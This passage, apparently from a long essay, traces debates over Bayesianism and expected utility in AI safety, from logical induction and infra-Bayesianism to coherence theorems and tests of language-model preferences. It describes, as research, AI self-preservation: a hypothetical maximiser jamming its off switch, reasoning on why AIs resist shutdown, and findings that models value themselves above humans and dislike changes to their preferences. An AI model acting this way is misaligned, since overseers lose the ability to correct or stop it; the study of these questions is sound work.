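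Kevin Van Horn, who repaired Cox's theorem, agreed with Chapman and said he had thought the point too obvious to mention. In his view, people use predicate logic to build models and probability to reason within them. This is sensible, but it means that probability theory is not the whole of rational thought. Chapman also objected, as Pei Wang did, that Bayes' rule doesn't supply hypotheses. He thought finding them was most of the hard work.

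Scott Alexander replied to Chapman in August 2013. He thought that most people either treat claims as true or false, or decide that nobody can know anything. In his view, Bayesians avoid both mistakes by holding beliefs to different degrees and changing them as evidence comes in, which helps even if they never calculate anything. This is a good reason to have credences, but it doesn't answer Chapman's objections, because a pluralist can have credences too.

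### Bayesians who test their models

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi had a different answer to the problem of missing hypotheses. In "Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics" (2013), they argued that good Bayesian work resembles Popper's picture of science. A statistician uses Bayes' rule to fit a model, then tries to refute it, and replaces or expands it if it fails. They treated the prior as one more assumption to test, not as anyone's belief. Gelman was among the world's most prominent Bayesians. Shalizi's blog had some influence on Steinhardt's essay.

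Suppose a coin lands heads ten times and then tails ten times. A Bayesian who assumes that the tosses are independent, and estimates only the coin's bias, will conclude that it is close to fair. The order of the tosses doesn't affect that calculation, so it can't reveal that they might not be independent. Gelman and Shalizi recommend simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. Only about one in 26,000 series of 20 independent tosses of a fair coin would switch between heads and tails no more than once, so the assumption of independence is almost certainly wrong.

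A follower of Jaynes can reply that the Bayesian should have included "sticky" coins among the hypotheses from the start, but the test also catches mistakes that nobody had thought of. In his reply to Steinhardt, Yudkowsky had suggested a different test, which was to worry when the best hypothesis scores far worse than it should if it were true. That test would miss this coin, because someone who believes the coin is fair expects a score of −20 bits from 20 tosses and gets exactly −20 whatever the order. A statistician has to think of counting the switches, since neither Bayes' rule nor the logarithmic score includes that step.

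Gelman also objected when other people defined Bayesianism for him. When a fellow statistician described it as the analysis of subjective beliefs, Gelman (2014) replied that one might as well define frequentism as "the analysis of simple random samples". He did not mind others using methods he found hard to interpret. *Bayesian inference is not what you think it is* (2025), a post on his blog, still counts checking and expanding a model as steps of Bayesian statistics. The best-known Bayesians on LessWrong and in statistics departments therefore disagreed about whether Bayes' rule could be the standard for everything else.

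### Laws and tools again

Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2018 with an essay called "Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking". Toolbox thinkers, he wrote, want many methods for different circumstances, and suspect that anyone who talks about a single best way doesn't know the other tools. Law thinkers accept that a best answer can exist even if no usable method finds it. For example, a driver with 30 towns to visit has about 4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips. One of them is the shortest, or ties for it, even if the driver can't find it and uses a rule of thumb instead.

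Critics on LessWrong said that Yudkowsky had retreated to a more defensible position. That is only partly fair, because in 2008 he had already compared Bayes to a law of physics and practical methods to car engines. But that year he also asked readers to choose between science and Bayes when the two disagreed about quantum mechanics, which was advice about what to believe, not just a description of an ideal. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* later added that statisticians mostly discover new methods by looking for techniques that work, and that searching for the Bayesian explanation hasn't been an especially productive way to find them.

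The comparison with the driver also leaves out Steinhardt and Yudkowsky's disagreement over what makes a method best. Everyone agrees on what makes one route shorter than another, but a method can be best on average under some prior or have the smallest possible loss in the worst case, and often no method is both. Someone has to decide which standard matters more, and the theorems on Yudkowsky's list settle that only for people who accept their premises. It was also unclear whether an ideal for reasoners with unlimited computing power was right for reasoners without it. By 2018 MIRI's own mathematicians had proposed another ideal, called logical induction, for reasoners who need time to work out what follows from what they know.

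## MIRI's mathematicians meet the limits of the Bayesian ideal, 2012 to 2026

The rules of probability require a perfect Bayesian to know the trillionth digit of pi without calculating it. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because a provable statement of arithmetic follows from any statement. The Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't worked out the digit would sensibly give each of the ten possibilities 10%, which breaks the rule.

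I. J. Good had noticed this problem of logical omniscience by 1950. It also weakens the coherence argument. Suppose you will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket on each possible value of the digit that pays $1 if that value is correct. Someone who has calculated that the digit is 7 can buy the ticket on 7 and be certain to make 90 cents. You would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every such loss. Ben Goertzel had raised much the same difficulty about Cox's theorem in early 2012. MIRI's researchers turned the complaint into a mathematical problem, and in the following years described the failures of the Bayesian ideal more exactly than most of its critics had.

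### Prices for theorems

You can be unsure what a computer will print because you don't know its input, which may depend on a coin toss you didn't see. You can also be unsure because, although you know the program and the input, you haven't had time to work out the result. Thinking harder can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) pointed out that probability theory covers only the first.

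You can easily be right about mathematics eventually by giving every statement a probability of 0 and changing it to 1 when someone proves it. In 2012 Abram Demski, who later joined MIRI, described a less trivial procedure whose probabilities also become consistent in the limit. The hard part is having sensible odds before there is a proof, as mathematicians do. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and his colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Zhang's result didn't prove the conjecture, and there was no rule for how much it should count.

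They proposed to treat the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents is a credence of 50%. Each day a slow process publishes a few more theorems, traders place orders, and the reasoner must buy or sell at its own prices. Suppose that sᵢ(φ) is the number of shares in statement φ that a trader buys on day i (a negative number if it sells), and Pᵢ(φ) is that day's price. After n days the trader is worth

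Σ sᵢ(φ) × (w(φ) − Pᵢ(φ))

summed over all the statements and days so far. Here w is one way of marking every statement true or false that agrees with the theorems published by day n, and w(φ) is 1 or 0 accordingly. A trader exploits the market if this sum, over all days and all such markings, never falls below some fixed loss but has no upper limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 30, the trader has risked no more than $15, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day for ever.

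A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, where "efficient" means that the time the trader needs to choose its orders grows no faster than some power of the number of days. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer program can produce such a market. Each day, the program adds more traders to a single combined trader, then looks for prices at which this combined trader makes no trades. Each trader's orders must change smoothly with the price, so between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is always one at which it does neither. This requirement avoids a paradox with statements such as "my price is below 50 cents", which everyone should buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 or above.

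Many good properties follow from this requirement. For instance, prices must settle down. If the price of a conjecture kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could make at least 20 cents a share on every swing by buying low and selling high. The settled prices obey the rules of probability. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can check them. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this in general. For every large enough n, the price of "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" will be high by day n, even if checking that output would take a thousand years. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

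Bayes' rule can't produce this behaviour. A Bayesian changes a credence only when evidence arrives, and never moves from a credence of 0 or 1, while the market's prices move because the traders have had longer to calculate. Treating each new theorem as evidence doesn't solve the problem, because no program can assign probabilities that agree with all the consequences of a theory as rich as arithmetic. Every hypothesis such a Bayesian starts with is therefore wrong somewhere, and the Bayesian's credences can swing back and forth instead of improving.

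"Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and has no method for choosing which questions are worth thinking about. Its guarantees apply only in the long run. One could replace the prices on the first million days with random numbers, and the market would still meet the criterion, since nobody can make an unlimited profit in a million days. So the criterion doesn't determine what odds to give the trillionth digit of pi today.

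### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) traced this and other problems to a single assumption, which they illustrated with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and his mind is big enough to hold every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Hutter's AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser, is like Alexei, while people and real machines are like Emmy.

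Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. A Bayesian starts with many complete descriptions of the world and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. If Emmy tried this, none of her starting descriptions would be correct. A description can be much shorter than the thing it describes, though, since a few laws of physics may generate a whole universe, and Demski and Garrabrant accepted that Emmy might know the exact laws and starting conditions. Even then, she couldn't work out most of what follows from them, and a Bayesian can credit a theory only for predictions that somebody has derived.

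Predicting other minds is harder still, because they can react to the prediction. If the builders of a road will look at your map of it and then build the road somewhere else, your map can't be accurate, however much paper you have. Similarly, two players of rock-paper-scissors can't both predict each other better than chance.

Bayes' rule keeps its worst-case guarantee on the logarithmic score even if all of Emmy's hypotheses are false. But her credences may oscillate forever, her estimates of averages may be badly wrong, and there is no similar guarantee about her actions.

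Expected utility is a problem too, because the standard formula needs P(o | a), the probability of an outcome if the agent takes action a. If Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't take that action, its probability is 0, and the formula requires dividing 0 by 0. Demski and Garrabrant also described a program that can take either $5 or $10. It looks for a proof about what each choice would bring, and takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. Given enough time, it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the program doesn't take the $10, and in logic a false statement implies anything.

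Yudkowsky had answered practical objections to Bayesianism by saying that an ideal can set the standard even if nobody can reach it. Demski and Garrabrant shared his taste for ideals, and compared themselves to a theorist whose colleague complains that no one would ever run her model. But they argued that the problems facing Emmy, their example of an embedded agent, are "different in kind" from the one AIXI solves, so a better approximation to AIXI won't tell her how to reason about herself.

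Hutter later studied these failures himself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state the common complaints about AIXI precisely and prove them. They worked mainly with a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

### Changing your mind without new evidence

Demski looked for a general account of belief that allowed for the time thinking takes, and found most of it in the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) explains how Jeffrey kept the rules of probability but loosened the link between evidence and belief.

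Jeffrey first dropped the assumption that people become certain of their evidence. Suppose you glimpse a cloth in dim light and come away 80% confident that it is red. If it is red, there is a 90% chance that it is your scarf, and if not, a 20% chance. Jeffrey's rule takes the weighted average:

new P(A) = q × P(A | B) + (1 − q) × P(A | not B)

Your credence that the cloth is your scarf becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%. When q is 1, this is Bayes' rule. A strict Bayesian would say you must be certain of something, perhaps of how the cloth looked to you. Demski wrote a dialogue in which Jeffrey replies that nobody can name a proposition that is certain and also accounts for the 80%. This is convincing as a claim about people, but an AI's designers can treat the camera's output as given. Demski admitted that without the problem of logical omniscience he couldn't imagine being very interested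 in the theory.

Jeffrey's other step, which matters more to AI, was to allow almost any change of mind. He did so because of a limit in philosophers' coherence argument for Bayes' rule, in which a bookmaker takes money from anyone who updates in a different way. The bookmaker has to know in advance how that person will update. If you don't know what you will conclude after studying a surprising proof, you have no plan for the bookmaker to exploit.

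Some long-run requirements on beliefs remain. Suppose a Bayesian thinks a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time, and finds both equally likely, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds of the second theory and each tail halves them. The Bayesian is 99.9% sure of the second theory whenever heads are ten ahead, and 99.9% sure of the first whenever tails are ten ahead. Both will keep happening forever. A bookmaker could buy tickets on a theory when they cost a tenth of a cent and sell them back at 99.9 cents. Demski concluded that rational beliefs have to converge, and that Bayes' rule alone doesn't ensure that they do.

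A Bayesian can fix this example by including a fair coin in the prior, but there are others. Brittany Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, described a coin that gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. Someone who treats the tosses as independent and starts out considering every bias equally likely will, after 1,023 tosses, give the next one a 67% chance of tails. The next 1,024 are all heads. A Bayesian can patch the prior again, but will have to keep doing so if the real world is too big for any list of hypotheses.

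Radical probabilism gives little help in the meantime. Demski wrote that no single update is irrational by its standards. If a doctor grows more confident that a patient is healthy after a positive test, that update immediately violates Bayes' rule, but it isn't enough to make her irrational under radical probabilism.

### Planning for the worst

In August 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posted as "Diffractor", published a different remedy in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy, introduced as a MIRI research associate on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), said there that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They hold it because every hypothesis they can use is simple enough for them to compute. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it might specify only that every second digit in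 a sequence is 0. Mathematically, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit this description, which philosophers call a credal set. The agent chooses the action with the best worst case over the set.

Suppose you have two urns to choose from, and the first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second also holds 100 balls, and you know that at least 30 are red and at least 40 black, but nothing about the other 30. You can have one ticket that pays $1 if a ball of the named colour comes out:

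| Ticket | Lowest expected value | Value by indifference | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either colour, first urn | 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| Red, second urn | 30 cents | 45 cents | 60 cents |
| Black, second urn | 40 cents | 55 cents | 70 cents |

A follower of Jaynes would apply the principle of indifference to the 30 unknown balls, expect half of them to be red, and take the ticket on black from the second urn. An infra-Bayesian would choose the first urn because its worst-case value, 50 cents, is the highest. This caution is sensible if the person offering the tickets also filled the second urn, but it costs 5 cents on average if nobody is trying to cheat and indifference is a fair guess.

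The infra-Bayesian avoids de Finetti's sure loss without settling on one probability, because her buying and selling prices can differ. She would pay at most 30 cents for the ticket on red and sell it for no less than 60. If she holds tickets on both colours, she knows they are worth exactly $1 together.

Ideas like this are much older than infra-Bayesianism, but Kosoy and Appel needed a way to update the set that would keep the agent from abandoning its own plans. In their example, you see the result of a fair coin toss and then say "heads" or "tails". You may be in either of two worlds, and you have no probabilities for them. In world 1, you get a reward of 1 if you name the side you see. In world 2, you get 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever you say. If it lands heads, you get 1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads".

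| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side you see | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The second plan is better. If the coin lands heads and you forget the branch where it landed tails, "heads" and "tails" could each earn you 1 or 0. The worst case is 0 for both, so you have no reason to follow your plan. Kosoy and Appel make the agent remember what it would have expected from the other branch, here 0.5 in World 1 and 0.25 in World 2. When it adds these amounts, the worst cases are 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", as before. A Bayesian can forget the other branch because it adds the same amount to the average for both options, but an agent that compares worst cases has to remember it because the amounts differ from world to world.

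Gelb, whose work MIRI initially commissioned, gave an example in which this caution avoids a loss. Omega, a very good predictor, picks one of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob. The answer to each is as likely to be yes as no. Bob may bet on his answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. The bet looks favourable, but Omega can predict Bob's answers and ask a question he will get wrong. Bob wins only when he would be right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for the possibility that Omega chooses questions this way and declines to bet. Bob could also avoid the loss by supposing that the right answer to the question he hears depends on how he was going to reply. Gelb called that an odd view of causes, though it is roughly how this game works.

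An agent that assumes the worst would never cross a room if it knew nothing about whether floors hold. Its set of possibilities has to exclude most disasters, and somebody has to decide which ones, much as a Bayesian has to choose a prior. Kosoy dealt with part of this problem in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) by having the agent learn the sets. The agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, and an adversary sets each machine's odds within limits that the agent doesn't know at first. She proved a bound on how far the agent's winnings fall short of what an agent that knew the limits could guarantee. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) uses the same standard and notes that it is easier to meet than the usual comparison with the best hypothesis in hindsight.

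The first working program came in May 2026. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent for simple repeated choices. It stores only the corner points of its set, just as three points are enough to describe a triangle. It did better in its worst case than ordinary learning agents, but this is a fairly weak result because it was designed to do so. The agent was also tested on Newcomb's problem, in which a good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind an open box with a thousand. It solved the problem by taking only the closed box.

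### Ngo and the lookup table

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that ideals of this kind tell us much about thinking. In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), he imagined an unintelligent machine with a table of the best responses to every possible series of events in the next million years. It would behave like a perfect superintelligence for that long, but nobody would study it to understand advanced AI, because looking things up is different from reasoning. Ngo thought the same of Solomonoff induction, which simulates every computable universe, and suspected that logical inductors had a similar fault.

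He also invented Alice, who takes literally the advice to be more like an ideal Bayesian. She stops counting old evidence, considers every evil-demon hypothesis she can think of, and calculates her credences to many decimal places. She sees no point in making predictions in advance, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from it. Her friend Bob keeps telling her to use common sense. His useful advice comes down to things like checking base rates, which frequentists recommend too.

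One reader replied with Yudkowsky's comparison to the Carnot engine, adding that writing equations on a car's engine won't improve the car, but a good engineer should still know them. Another credited five of the seven biggest successes of his career to noticing where a system failed to combine a prior with evidence properly. In one case, a spelling checker raised two probabilities to different powers for no good reason, and he found that its designers had tested it partly on the data they had used to build it. Frequentists would condemn that mistake just as firmly, but Bayes' rule showed him where to look. His story is a better answer to Ngo than the Carnot comparison because it describes a real system that someone improved.

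Four years later, in Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), he divided Bayesianism into five claims and said who rejects each:

| Claim | Who drops it |
|---|---|
| Propositions are either true or false | Ngo |
| Each one gets a credence | Traditional theorists of knowledge |
| Credences are subjective | Frequentists |
| They obey the rules of probability at every moment | Logical inductors |
| They change only by Bayes' rule | Radical probabilists |

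Ngo's objection is the most basic. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, which would mean there are no mountains. He concluded that people should judge whole models by how close they come to the truth, and that Bayes' rule applies only when someone has already built all the relevant models and exactly one of them is right. He pointed out that if each doctorate in fundamental physics had supplied even one bit of evidence about quantum gravity, physicists would have solved it many times over. Most of their work instead goes into constructing theories.

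Max More had recommended fuzzy logic to the Extropians in 1995, and Ngo now saw it as a step in the right direction. He thought Popper's critical rationalism came closest to his own position, but he didn't follow Popper in rejecting induction.

A commenter defended Jaynes by arguing that an approximation has an error in metres rather than a degree of truth, and that a vague word has several meanings, about which a Bayesian can be uncertain. Ngo answered with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years. If the friend never considered whether people who have uploaded their minds or frozen themselves would count as extinct, there may be no fact about what he meant. The commenter replied that a Bayesian can stay uncertain about the meaning even after learning every physical fact. The mathematics allows this, but it fits badly with Jaynes's view that a probability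 describes missing information, because it is hard to say what information is missing here.

### Still Bayesian?

The people who did this work disagree about whether to call it Bayesian. Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that "embedded agents are non-Bayesian". The next year Demski called radical probabilism Bayesian "in the most important sense", because it still treats probabilities as somebody's degrees of belief. Aryal and colleagues presented their theory as a generalisation and checked that it gives Bayes' rule when the agent has ordinary probabilities for everything. Ngo thought the label didn't matter much.

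It matters more for Jaynes, who held that the same information always fixes the same probabilities. All three theories extend Bayesianism in the broad sense but abandon this stronger doctrine, which had persuaded Yudkowsky. According to the article *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey denied that there is any ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world. Jaynes had spent much of his career looking for one. Two logical inductors can be given the same theorems and forever assign different probabilities to statements that the theorems neither prove nor refute. An infra-Bayesian often has no single probability for an event.

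Garrabrant and colleagues cited Jaynes with approval on learning from observation, but they based their criterion on the betting arguments of de Finetti and others, not on Cox's theorem as Jaynes had. Like Jaynes, they wrote down a simple requirement for a reasoner and proved what follows from it. Infinitely many markets satisfy their requirement, whereas Jaynes meant his requirements to leave the robot only one correct answer.

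## Is a capable AI a utility maximiser? Arguments and tests, 2018 to 2026

While MIRI's mathematicians revised the theory of belief, other researchers asked whether a capable AI would maximise expected utility. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had argued that it would, because others could exploit any agent that didn't. From 2018, critics re-examined each step of that argument. By 2025, researchers could also test the claim by running experiments on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots.

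### A utility function for every machine

In 2018 Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepted that a superintelligent AI would look coherent to us, since it would notice any exploitable failing that we could notice. He denied that this tells us what the AI will do. Take any policy, meaning a rule that fixes an action for every possible history, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

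The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so it maximises U. A robot that only twitches is an expected utility maximiser in this sense, and it has no tendency to gather resources or resist being switched off.

The construction works because the axioms allow U to depend on the whole history. The money pump hurts an agent that cares only about what it owns at the end, but someone who enjoys bartering might gladly pay three dollars for an afternoon of it. Shah added that most of the axioms are about lotteries. Without chance, they would require only that the agent's preferences be transitive, and it is hard to see how transitivity could make a machine dangerous.

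Ronny Fernandez conceded in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that the argument was technically sound, but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore the connection is to say that a utility function explains behaviour only if it is simpler than the behaviour, judged by how long it takes to write down. The twitching robot's utility function is as long as its program. "Win at chess" is short, yet it helps predict a chess program's moves in positions nobody has seen before.

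Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a weaker version of the old argument, that agents are under pressure to become coherent. A machine that already has inconsistent preferences about outcomes does better by its own standards if it makes them consistent. The preferences must have a source, which could be training. If engineers reward a system for results, one that keeps returning to where it started gets less reward, so training tends to remove that behaviour. I find this the most convincing reason to expect goal-directed AI, but it depends on how engineers train machines and doesn't need a theorem about rationality.

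### Ties and gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the argument at an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he went through the results that AI safety writers had cited, including the four that Yudkowsky had challenged Steinhardt's side to refute in 2014. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. The betting argument is, but it constrains only credences, and Cox's theorem is also about beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than others, but it assumes that the agent can rank everything. None of these results proves that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choices that are worse by its own standards. Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked the completeness axiom.

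An agent can lack a preference between two things because it values them equally or because its preferences have a gap. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you value them equally, adding a dollar to the egg should make you prefer the egg. If you still can't choose, your preferences have a gap and so violate completeness.

Suppose you prefer an egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but have no preference between an album and either of them. You start with the egg and the dollar. A dealer offers to swap them for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. Your preferences allow both swaps, but after making them you have lost a dollar.

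Your preferences don't force you to make the swaps either. Thornley proposed a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. You turned down A when you took the album, so you now refuse A-minus and keep the album. You lose nothing by doing this, because you had no preference between the album and A-minus. The rule could force a bad choice only if every option left were worse than something you had given up, and an agent that looks ahead would avoid that position. Thornley's proof therefore assumes the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the last one. It also assumes the agent's strict preferences are transitive.

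The rule is a more precise version of the committee's practice of not reopening settled questions. An agent needs a memory to follow it, because its choices depend on its past. For example, you might swap the album for the egg alone if you had found the album in the attic, but not if you had given up the egg and a dollar to get it.

John Wentworth had once thought that such gaps were harmless. In *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell explained that Nate Soares had changed his mind. An agent with gaps may avoid sure losses, they argued, and still miss gains. Their example is a pair of people who share a pizza and accept a trade only if both prefer the new topping:

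| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Together, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of them. Suppose there is an even chance that they start with mushroom and someone offers anchovy, or that they start with anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. If both give up their vetoes in advance, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. John's average rises from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5. When the chances are uneven, they can waive their vetoes at random, with probabilities that leave the total amount of anchovy unchanged. If they sign such contracts wherever they lack a preference, they end up with a single complete ranking.

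This gives an agent a reason to fill its gaps if it can bind itself and roughly knows what offers to expect. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged several difficulties, including that John and David must agree about which offers are likely, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. *Let's look for coherence theorems* formalises the general claim that one can strictly improve any strategy that doesn't maximise utility, and proves it false. So some agents will gain by becoming maximisers, but not necessarily all.

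Thornley wanted to use gaps in an agent's preferences to make AI safer. In 2013 Yudkowsky had asked Steinhardt to describe an AI that pursues a goal and leaves its off switch alone, and Steinhardt couldn't. Suppose a robot will make 5 paperclips if people switch it off today and 100 if they don't. A maximiser would give up a paperclip to jam the switch. Thornley's agent prefers making more paperclips to fewer if it is switched off, and likewise if it isn't, but it has no preference between an outcome where it is switched off and one where it isn't. If it tries to jam the switch, which might fail, it will make 4 paperclips if it is switched off and 99 if it isn't. Both results are worse than if it hadn't tried, so it leaves the switch alone.

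Complete preferences make it much harder to build an AI that allows itself to be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out six assumptions from Thornley's later work, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't care whether anyone has tampered with the shutdown button. Under these assumptions the agent acts on its preferences about results, so even a well-meaning AI will tend to prevent shutdown if it thinks it can do more good while running. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also recommends building AIs with incomplete preferences. It would drop the continuity axiom too, so that some values could outrank others however much of the lesser value was at stake. Some safety researchers now want designers to leave out these axioms, which economists introduced as marks of rationality.

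### Asking for a prediction

Richard Ngo had meanwhile asked whether anyone had ever tested the theory. His written dialogue with Yudkowsky in 2021 began with Yudkowsky's failed forecast that AI would become powerful by improving itself. But engineers had made great progress first by training larger neural networks. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky's claims about goals could fail in a similar way. Yudkowsky answered that his old argument was about a later stage, and wasn't false just because other things had happened first.

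Ngo then asked for successful predictions made with expected utility theory. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme. He argued that people whom evolution had shaped to survive on the savanna could reach the moon because the ability to find a path to a goal is a simple pattern that carries over to new places. Ngo wanted a prediction made in advance. Yudkowsky replied that most of the theory's predictions are already common sense, such as that people will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making money. He suggested that doubters work through a few dozen examples of choices that seem to break the theory, and work out how to extract money from whoever made each one.

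Ngo saw this as a warning sign. He said that probability theory had led to surprising results, such as most applications of the central limit theorem, and that expected utility theory should have done the same if it was as deep as Yudkowsky thought. Yudkowsky said that he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as such a success, but that this would be too easy. He thought we have only two examples of general optimisers, natural selection and human beings, and have to reason from those. Their disagreement repeated the dispute over many worlds, with Ngo defending the scientific rule that Yudkowsky had asked his readers to override in 2008.

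Ngo had the stronger argument in this exchange, because Yudkowsky's examples fit too many theories. A person with gaps in her preferences, or circular preferences about cities, also looks for a way round the regulation. But Yudkowsky did make one testable forecast. He said that if engineers train a "large blob of layers" until it solves many new problems, it will, roughly, assign values to outcomes and likelihoods to possible futures, and multiply the two to decide where to put its resources.

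### Fitting utilities to language models

Less than four years later Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested part of this forecast. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The descriptions form 124,750 possible pairs, so a program picked the ones likely to be most informative. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" counted as having no preference.

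They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose these numbers to fit the answers:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. If x's average is higher by 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time when each variance is 0.5, and 69% of the time when each variance is 2.

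Shah had pointed out that one can always construct a utility function to match past behaviour. This test is harder to pass, because the 500 averages and 500 variances have to predict choices that were not used to fit them. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Random preferences among three outcomes would be circular 25% of the time, but the largest models' preferences were circular less than 1% of the time.

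More capable models also valued lotteries more as an expected utility maximiser would. The utility they gave a lottery was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For instance, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election was roughly what one would calculate from the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time.

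Some of the utilities were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their preferences had reversed. This resembles the drive to protect one's goals that Omohundro described, though Mazeika and colleagues noted that giving a future low utility isn't the same as resisting it.

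Their design was unlikely to reveal one of Thornley's gaps, because a model with no preference between the egg and the album still had to print a letter. The researchers took decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but to look for a gap they needed to add a dollar to one side and see whether the model's choices changed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test with moral dilemmas that lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends". It leaves those answers out of the rankings and reports their frequency separately.

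One of the study's results also counts against the ideal, because larger models moved towards a well-known human inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum later, and found that larger models discount the future hyperbolically, as people do. Suppose an agent divides a sum by 1 + 0.1n when it is n months away. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,200 in three months, which is worth only $923 to it. But it prefers $1,200 in fifteen months to $1,000 in twelve, because it values them at $480 and $455. If it always discounts from the present, it will choose the later sum now and switch to the earlier one a year from now, and a dealer could charge it for both decisions.

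### From answers to actions

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what they do. Nearly all of Mazeika and colleagues' evidence concerns stated preferences. In *Alignment Revisited* (2025), Gu, Wang and Han compared models' general principles with their choices in detailed situations, some of which differed only in wording. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that these situations were still hypothetical, since a model asked about sacrificing one life to save five has no reason to think that anyone will live or die. Its experiments offer models a choice between real tasks. It also cites a 2026 study in which Yamin and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference and found only moderate coherence.

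*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) again fits utilities to models' choices, this time with seven newer models and outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 cases. The study then used these rankings in experiments on behaviour, and its subtitle reports "a utility-behavior gap". If that result holds up, a utility function can summarise a model's answers very well without driving its actions. Bostrom's paperclip AI would be harmless if it only ranked outcomes with paperclips at the top and did nothing to get them.

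### Consistent and inconsistent failures

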